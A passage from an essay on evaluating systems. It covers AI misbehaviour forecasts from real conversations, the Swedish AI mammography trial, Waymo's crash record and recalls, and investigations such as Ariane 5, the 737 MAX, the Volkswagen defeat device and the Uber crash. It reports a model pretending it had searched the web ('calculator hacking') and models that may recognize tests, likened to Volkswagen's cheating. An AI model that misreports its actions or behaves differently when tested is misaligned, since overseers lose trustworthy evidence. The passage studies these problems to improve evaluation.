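Developers who see a bad score can train the model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic doing this with older Claude models, using a test that puts the model in fictional ethical dilemmas. The training improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a good score no longer indicated good behaviour elsewhere.

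Other kinds of training carried over better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, although giving advice is a different task from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's principles, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. A score is thus better evidence when the developers reached it without training on anything that resembles the test. SMIRK's developers similarly kept three human figures out of their training data. A buyer who sees only the score cannot check whether the developers took such a precaution.

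### Tests built from real use

Developers can make a test resemble use by building it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an existing OpenAI model, removed information that identified the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. They had the new model write the next answer, and a grading program counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the answers. They used the rates to forecast the new model's misbehaviour after release. This is random sampling from the operational profile, with the old model's conversations used in place of the new model's.

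These tests are hard to tell from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the rebuilt conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones.

Williams and colleagues checked the forecasts against about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but used a method they had updated after the release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, forecasts from the rebuilt conversations were right about whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's existing tests also cover, these forecasts were right in 12 of 13 cases. The existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of 13, about the rate expected by chance.

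The assumption that nothing would change was a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the rebuilt conversations gave a better forecast than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but they were no better on average by the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. They did better on 8 of the 11 kinds that changed substantially, which are the ones developers most need to know about.

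The largest forecasting error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, so that any remaining difference had to come from the test environment. Most of the large errors came from that environment. They calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

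Reproducing the environment is harder for an agent that edits files and sends requests over a network, because running an untested model on live systems is risky. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the responses of those systems, and a third guess which of two records was real. When the imitator had no extra resources, the third model mistook the imitation for the real record 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, almost exactly chance, when the imitator could consult the original record, the code as it stood that day and a database of past responses.

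Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. For six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise in work with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest, probably because people seldom used chatbots for such work at the time.

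Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, an automated audit that stages artificial high-stakes situations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations, which can't be told apart from the rankings alone. Everyday chats may reveal something about behaviour when the stakes are high, or Petri's scores may mostly reflect everyday faults such as giving in to users too easily.

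Tests built from real use can rely on wrong labels, as other tests can. The same grading program counted misbehaviour before and after release, so if it overlooks some kind of deception both times, the forecast will look accurate. Williams and colleagues also had to leave out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and the forecasts may not hold for these groups and conversations.

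Tests that use real data can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a test of a million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of containing. They suggest including more conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting the rates for this, much as Angell and colleagues reweight answers from an unsafe model. But reweighting can't add kinds of conversation that are missing from the records, and a new model may be able to do things that nobody thought of asking the old one to do.

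## Trials and operating records of deployed systems

Once a system is in service, testers can observe its real operational profile instead of imitating it. They then have to record what happens and find something to compare it with. A randomized trial, like those used for drugs, gives the most reliable comparison.

### A trial of radiologists with AI

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested a different arrangement on about half of 105,934 women. An AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, and the system marked suspicious areas for them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced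 breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next, or within two years if no further screening is due. These cancers were the trial's main outcome, because finding more tumours is of little use if screening still misses the dangerous ones. To pass, the trial had to rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20 percent higher with AI than without it. The measured ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent range of 0.65 to 1.18. The new arrangement passed because the upper end of that range was below 1.20.

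The trial did not show a reduction in these diagnoses. ecancer's article reports that AI-supported screening reduces them by 12 percent, but the range around that estimate also includes an increase of 18 percent. If the true reduction is 12 percent, a trial would need about 570,000 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, more than ten times as many as took part.

The rise in the share of cancers found at screening, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, is statistically significant but easy to misread, because the share goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, even if it prevents no interval cancers. With 338 cancers found at screening and the control group's 93 interval cancers, the share would have been 78.4 percent, which is more than two thirds of the rise.

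Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. The next screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and finding those early is the purpose of the programme. Others may be tumours that would never have caused illness, and treating those does only harm. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that studies of later screening rounds with the same women would help show the long-term benefits and risks.

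This is the kind of evidence London had in mind when he compared models with drugs. It is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole but weaker evidence for the AI system by itself, because a tumour that the system scored low still counts as a success if the single radiologist saw it. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists, since at least one radiologist read every image. The trial also used only one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

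Researchers have tested such systems on their own by running them on old mammograms. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study of 249,402 screenings, compared the first of the two radiologists with an AI system set to clear healthy women equally often. The system found 1,273 of the 2,033 cancers and the first radiologists found 1,291, but often not the same ones. The system found fewer of the cancers detected at screening (1,156 against 1,252) and more of the interval cancers (117 against 39). This is partly because a cancer counts as detected at screening only if the radiologists found it. Even so, two readers of similar skill who miss different tumours will find more together than either alone, which would help to explain the Swedish result.

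Results also depend on the threshold for calling a woman back for further tests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covered 115,973 cases at five screening services. AI alone found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.5 for the first radiologist, but it would also have called back 6.5 percent of women, compared with the radiologist's 5.5 percent.

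### Waymo's crash record

Nobody assigns car journeys to human and robot drivers by lot, so the comparison group has to come from statistics. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. These counts follow from the figures it publishes:

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
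|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

The column for human drivers is an estimate. Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes in the counties where its cars operate, and with official estimates of how far people drive there. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Then they weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives in it. The weighting matters because human crash rates vary widely by place. The human benchmark is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and under 2 in Phoenix.

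The researchers also have to count crashes the same way for human drivers and for Waymo. Official statistics often give the number of crashes, but an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. Dividing human crashes by human miles would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are. Police also never hear of about 32 percent of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for this. This correction is the most debatable step, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82.

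Three serious crashes are too few for a precise estimate. If crashes happen at random, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8 over the same distance, which puts the reduction between 85 and 99 percent. Even the smallest reduction in that range is large, so the conclusion holds. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and the distance is still slightly short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths.

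Many critics object that Waymo's own staff did much of this work. Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes* reports this objection and Waymo's reply that the papers were peer-reviewed and that researchers can have the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* concedes that outside analysis would be more credible. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has since done some, and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile in four cities, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). That is close to Waymo's own figure. IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage, which companies don't have to report. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS notes that other companies keep their mileage private, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

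A second complaint is that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Streetsblog NYC makes this complaint in the headline *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). Waymo answers that it wants to know how its cars change current road safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which allow a partial comparison with a higher standard. Injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92 percent lower than for all human drivers and 90 percent lower than for people in the newest cars, which have modern safety equipment, so newer cars explain little of the difference. It is unknown how much smaller the difference would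 be if Waymo's cars were compared only with sober drivers.

A report by a group called Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with Waymo's count of three crashes in 271 million miles, or one per 90 million. To do better, the for-hire fleet would need a crash rate about a twentieth of the one Waymo estimates for human drivers in the cities where it operates. It seems more likely that the report and Waymo use different definitions.

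As with the radiologists, the record covers a system that includes people. Remote staff answer queries that the cars send when their software cannot interpret a situation. The crash rates therefore show how often a failure gets past the rest of the system and ends in a crash, but not how often the cars' perception fails.

### Failures that the crash record leaves out

In November 2025, Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways, after years of driving on them autonomously. The following spring, its cars started to enter lanes closed for construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists one case in Phoenix on April 11 and five on April 19 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognize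 the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding some other hazard.

Waymo took its cars off freeways, changed the software to better recognize zones with closed lanes and slow down in them, and began returning to freeways on June 25. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three on November 9. Another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred Waymo from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It had no final remedy at the end of November.

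Waymo's safety figures and the ban can both be right, although Sataua, reporting for Fortune, presents them as if one cast doubt on the other. None of the construction-zone entries caused a collision, so none could appear in a count of crashes, and the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways anyway. Including the entries would hardly have changed the average. If one such entry in a hundred ended in a serious injury, the 24 entries in these reports would add about a quarter of a crash to Waymo's three, and the reduction would still be 94 percent. But a road worker standing behind the cones does not face the average risk, and the crashes that Waymo prevents at city intersections do not make that worker safer.

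Cars in one fleet can also make the same mistake. Seven Waymo cars misread a row of cones on one day, presumably because they ran the same software. When a human driver misreads the cones, the next driver may well read them correctly. Calculations that treat each mile as an independent trial don't account for these shared failures.

Construction zones are foreseeable, since any list of freeway conditions would include them. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, writes that Waymo expands only after closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Those tests evidently missed particular closures in combination with other hazards, and the repair in June did not cover all of these combinations either.

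The recall over flooded roads is a simpler case. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to water too deep to cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water as potentially impassable, slowed down and drove on. It made the wrong decision after perceiving the hazard correctly, so a test of the detector alone would have missed the failure. The same day, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain to exclude places and weather with a raised risk of flooding on fast roads. The relief valve's makers also had the option of excluding cold climates.

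Waymo's record carries over to some new conditions. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that after 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where the road layouts and traffic patterns were new to it, Waymo had counted 86 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark there. Crash rates from the earlier cities would have roughly predicted this result. They gave no reason to expect the trouble with freeway closures, however, and no way to distinguish the two cases in advance.

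### Software that hospitals tested again

A well-known warning about relying on a developer's own figures concerns a model sold to hospitals by Epic, a large American maker of health-record software. The model monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with what had happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

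One measure of a sepsis model is how often it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent for its model, but Wong and colleagues found 63 percent. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18 percent of all hospital stays but missed 67 percent of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, and it flagged only 183 whom they had not given antibiotics in time.

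Epic has since revised the model, so these numbers describe an earlier version. They still show how long a weak model can stay in use if nobody compares its alerts with outcomes. Doctors see which alerts were right and which wasted their time, but they seldom learn when the model failed to give an alert it should have.

Recall records cover more devices, but in less detail. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) matched 950 AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration with the agency's recall notices. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, about 43 percent of which came within a year of authorization. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This does not prove that clinical studies would have prevented the recalls, because makers don't choose at random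 whether to run them. The other 890 devices may also have faults, since a device is recalled only when somebody notices a fault, and the sepsis model shows how hard faults can be to notice.

### Records of a system that has since changed

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) describes an example. Waymo's software had long included a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, a new release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove past the flashing lights.

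Waymo's engineers noticed in October that its cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and by November 17 they had updated the whole fleet. There were 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The miles driven before August were good evidence about the old software, but no number of them could have revealed a fault introduced later.

Waymo pools all software releases in its statistics because each release alone would have too few crashes to analyze. It adds that recent miles make up a larger share of the total because the fleet has grown. In the four cities with the longest record, the total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 262.7 million by June 2026, so about 35 percent of the miles come from the last six months. This makes the pooled statistics more representative of recent software, but six months can contain several releases.

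How many miles the cars must drive to test an update depends on the claim. In early 2026 they covered about 3.5 million miles a week in those four cities. By the 3/*p* rule, a new release would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it is safer than human drivers in this respect. The cars could drive that far in four weeks, so this claim can be tested again after every release. Showing that a release is as good as Waymo's own record of one serious crash in 90 million miles would take some 270 million miles without one, or about a year and a half, which is too long to repeat for every release.

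Medicine has the same problem over a longer period. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the Swedish trial tested version 1.7.0 of the product Transpara. The last women joined in December 2022, and the full results came out in January 2026. Interval cancers take up to two years to appear, so evidence on the outcome that matters most will always lag behind an update by at least that long.

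Developers could shorten the wait by running the old and new versions on the same stored images. If the outputs agree on all but a share ε of the images, and radiologists act on the same output in the same way, the rate of interval cancers can rise by at most ε. But that rate is only 1.55 per 1,000, so disagreement on one image in 1,000 could still raise it by up to about two thirds. Someone would therefore have to examine the images on which the versions disagree. The method is weaker for cars, because a different decision changes what the car's sensors record afterwards.

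### The price of evidence from use

Operating records are most informative about harms that are common and easy to recognize, such as injury crashes, with 183 in Waymo's data and hundreds more in the estimate for human drivers. For a kind of accident that has never happened, the same 271 million miles rule out only rates above about one per 90 million miles, a distance the fleet drives in about six months. A fault that would cause a disaster twice a year is therefore compatible with the record so far, and a larger fleet would encounter it sooner. There is no record for driving in snow, because Waymo's cities get hardly any.

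Each entry in such a record is an event that affected someone. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that even the interim safety analysis of the mammography trial needed 80,033 women. That was three quarters of the eventual total, and the analysis could conclude only that detection had not declined. If the software had been missing tumours, many women would have been wrongly told they had no sign of cancer before researchers could see the problem in the data.

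Delaying the release of self-driving cars can also cause harm. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which modelled the release of cars only slightly safer than human drivers and found that this prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had 55 more serious crashes over the same 271 million miles. The argument is persuasive for cars that are safer from the start, but Waymo's cars drove the miles that established this after their release. Until then, the case for release had to rest on tests, simulation and analysis. The argument is also based on total harm to everyone on the road, and the workers on Route 101 had no say in whether to bear their part of the risk.

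## Investigations of systems that passed their tests and failed

Operating records can show that a system went wrong, as they did when Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes in 2026. Finding out why the tests missed the fault usually takes an investigation, in which people recover the hardware, read the code and ask what the test plan left out. Five of the six cases below involve no machine learning, so they can be compared with the sixth, a fatal crash of a self-driving test car.

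### Table entries that nobody expected to use

In October 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that his Pentium computer made errors in division. Three Pentiums gave the same wrong answer for 1/824,633,702,441, while his older computers gave the right one. The Pentium, then Intel's newest processor, calculated a quotient two binary digits at a time, using a table of 2,048 entries to choose each step. Five entries held 0 instead of 2. A division that used one of them subtracted too little, and later steps could not correct the error.

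Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table from the transistors under a microscope. He found 16 missing entries, all along one edge of the region that should contain 2, and 11 of them were harmless. Intel had blamed a script that failed to copy some entries. Shirriff thinks the pattern better fits a mathematical mistake in which somebody wrongly lowered a boundary line by an eighth. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had suspected the same.

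Boundary tests are good at finding misplaced boundaries, but Pratt describes an obstacle to using them here. To exercise every entry, a tester has to find a division that reaches it. If the engineers believe that no division reaches an entry, nobody will look for one. The error that emptied the five entries probably also made them seem unreachable.

Random testing doesn't depend on that belief. About one random division in 9 billion goes wrong, so by the 3/*p* rule 27 billion divisions would have had a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault. Pratt estimates that a Pentium does 9 billion divisions in 75 minutes, so the divisions would have taken less than four hours, plus the time to check the answers. But the test needed a working chip, because simulating a chip's circuits is far slower. Intel's own testing found the fault in May 1994, when the Pentium had been on sale since the previous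 year. Comparing all 2,048 entries with the mathematical limits on each would have taken less work, and Intel could have done it before anyone made a chip.

Intel first treated the fault as trivial. Its white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994), estimated that an average user would meet it once in 27,000 years. At one error in 9 billion divisions, that works out at about 900 divisions a day. The estimate treated the operands as random, but few people divide random numbers. Pratt had a program start from the number 1 and repeatedly add, subtract, multiply and divide the results, and it made 12 faulty divisions in 50 million, or one in 4 million. At that rate, the same user would meet an error every 12 years. For whole numbers below 100 with a millionth subtracted, about one division in 400 was off by at least one part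 in a million, which would mean two such errors a day. For example, the Pentium gave 0.333329 for 4.999999/14.999999 instead of 0.33333329.

In Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, Pratt said that "the error rate is extraordinarily dependent on the application." Edelman (1997) thought it might be infeasible to evaluate the risk to users. Shirriff mostly sides with Intel, because Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the error in real work. But a user can't notice a wrong ninth digit without a second computer to compare, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence. Intel eventually replaced the chips for anyone who asked, at a cost of $475 million.

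The fault could occur only with divisors just below five particular values (when scaled to lie between 1 and 2), about one divisor in 200. Programmers could avoid every error by checking for those divisors and multiplying both numbers by a suitable constant before dividing. Developers can't use a similar workaround for a pedestrian detector that misses thirty people with nothing visible in common, because they don't know which inputs to check for.

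### A clock that drifted

On February 25, 1991, a battery of Patriot missiles, an American air-defence system, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the investigation by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the software measured time.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count for its calculations using only 24 binary digits. A tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, so the converted time fell slightly behind. After detecting a missile, the radar used the time and the missile's speed to calculate a small region of sky, the range gate, in which to look for it next. The figures in GAO's table fit a simple formula for how far the gate moved off target:

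$$\text{shift}\approx 9.54\times10^{-7}\,v\,t$$

For a missile travelling at a speed *v* of 2,000 metres per second, the gate shifted by 55 metres after 8 hours of running and by 137 metres after 20 hours, which left the missile outside it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, and its gate had shifted by 687 metres.

The designers had expected a mobile system that would stay in one place for a few hours and shoot at aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to Mach 2. In the war, it ran for long periods against Scuds, which flew at about Mach 5. Since the shift depends on speed multiplied by time, either slower targets or shorter runs would have hidden the problem. This is a corner case, like the relief valve that failed only when it was both old and cold. After three hours, even a Scud would have been only about 20 metres from the centre of the gate, so the system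 would have passed a test of that length.

An endurance test would have exposed the drift, and the Army ran one after the accident. But nobody needed a new test by then. On February 11 the Army had received Israeli data showing a shift of 20 percent of the gate after 8 hours. The shift grows in proportion to time and tracking fails at 50 percent, so the limit is

$$8\times\frac{50}{20}=20\text{ hours}$$

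According to GAO, officials did not work this out from the data, because they assumed other users were not running their systems for 8 hours at a time. They corrected the software and on February 21 warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have removed the error. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26.

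In this case engineers had grounds to extrapolate, because they had a known law and a measurement to go with it, but they lacked the operational profile. American commanders had also declined to attach data recorders to their batteries, fearing that the recorders might cause a shutdown, so the evidence about actual running times and accuracy had to come from Israel.

### Software proven on another rocket

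Ariane 5, a European launcher, broke up about 39 seconds into its first flight on June 4, 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and motion. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

One part of that software aligned the unit before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On early Ariane rockets, this allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, but it had no purpose on Ariane 5. The software calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value went over the limit. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran identical software, shut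 down about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data that the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the air tore the rocket apart.

Engineers had subjected the unit to environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5. They had also simulated many complete flights, including off-course trajectories and equipment failures. But the unit's own tests did not use Ariane 5's trajectory, and in the flight simulations a software model replaced the real unit.

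Both omissions were deliberate. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so testers working from it had no reason to include the trajectory. The project originally planned to use the real unit in the flight simulations but dropped this in 1992, partly because the test electronics could not match the unit's precision and partly because engineers considered the unit already qualified. The Inquiry Board accepts these arguments as technically valid but thinks it would have been better to give up some precision and test the whole system. In a separate review of US defence software, GAO found similar weaknesses, including tests against inaccurate models and missing tests of the integrated system.

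The Board concludes that engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it the acceleration signals predicted for the flight. One such test would have been enough, because the failure was certain on that trajectory.

Engineers had also nearly caught the fault through analysis. They identified seven variables that might overflow but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin, which was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. The designers had also chosen to have the computer shut down after an error, because they had planned for random hardware failures, in which a working backup takes over. The backup had the same software fault, so it could not help.

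### Pilots as part of the system

Boeing gave the 737 MAX, a version of its 737 airliner with larger engines, a function called MCAS to improve its handling at steep angles. When a reading from one sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It could push the nose down again a few seconds after the pilots corrected the movement. On October 29, 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people.

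Boeing had tested an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator. According to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing's engineers reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor fault that might cause it. In a real aircraft, the same fault also shakes the control column and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings. The airline crews therefore had to work out which of several simultaneous problems mattered, while the simulator pilots faced a single clear one. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the movement and counter it within seconds, so it rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

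The test included the tail movement, but Boeing had assumed how well the pilots, in effect a component of the system, would respond to it. A US House of Representatives committee found evidence against that assumption. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. There was also some evidence for the assumption. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the electric control of the tail and landed safely. A handful of skilled pilots could easily have passed every test even if many ordinary crews would fail.

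Bloomfield and Rushby classify the 737 MAX and Ariane 5 accidents as system failures, in which components that meet their own requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated, sometimes triggered by a component fault. The 737 MAX's MCAS software responded to a high sensor reading as its designers intended, so it would also have passed more thorough tests against those intentions.

### A car that recognized its test

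Regulators traditionally measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed this test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. Two were Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat, that had met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit, so ordinary driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

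In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and atmospheric pressure to detect the official emissions test. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back at other times. Volkswagen admitted this and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

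The test was misleading because the car could distinguish the official test conditions from all others. The emissions limit and the instruments were sound, and anyone could have listed road driving as a condition to test. Passing the official test a million times would have shown only how the car behaved on that schedule. Even in the laboratory, a small departure from the schedule was informative. When California's regulator ran one part of the test repeatedly, emissions rose as the run went on.

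Investigators could find Volkswagen's rule for detecting emissions tests in the code, see which signals it used, and design tests it would not detect. If a language model recognizes tests, testers have to experiment to find out which cues it uses.

### A pedestrian with a changing label

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did:

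| Seconds before impact | Label given to her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and unknown | switching between the two above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
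| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But whenever the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving across the road. It then assigned her a typical goal for the new label, such as driving along a lane. The designers had not included crossing the road as a goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

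The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, by design, suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The software was also designed not to brake hard unless doing so would prevent the collision. The car hit her at 39 mph. Braking at the software's maximum for the full 1.2 seconds would have cut that to roughly 17 mph, but a limit on how abruptly braking could build up also ruled this out. Volvo, which made the car, had equipped it with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched that off during autonomous driving because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the others.

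The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and cited research showing that people monitor automation badly, and do worse as it becomes more reliable. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier and rarely checked the video from inside its cars. Like Boeing, Uber relied on a person to respond within seconds despite evidence that the person might not. It had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

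Uber's cars had covered this test route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this on a closed course with motorized dummies. Uber therefore knew about the hazard and had the equipment for the missing test, which was to send a dummy across the road and let the software respond without help. The 50,000 trips were a poor substitute because when an operator braked for a pedestrian, no one could see what the software would have done.

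A learned component probably labelled the objects, since NTSB describes the development of such systems as relying on machine learning, and labelling is where one would expect it. The labels were wrong and unstable, but wrong labels are normal for a learned component. Because of the rule for discarding positions, the labelling errors also led to errors in predicting where the pedestrian was going. That rule was a design decision, as were the missing goal and the suppressed braking. Ariane 5's designers made a comparable choice when they had a unit stop sending usable data after an error in a function the rocket didn't need.

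After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In a simulation of the accident, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original impact. It also labelled the pedestrian correctly, so we can't tell from the simulation how much the design changes would have helped with the old labels. I can't rule out that the learned component shares some of the blame, but the specification and the surrounding system account for most of the missed chances to prevent her death.

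### What was missing

The cases can be sorted by what the tests lacked, although some belong in more than one group.

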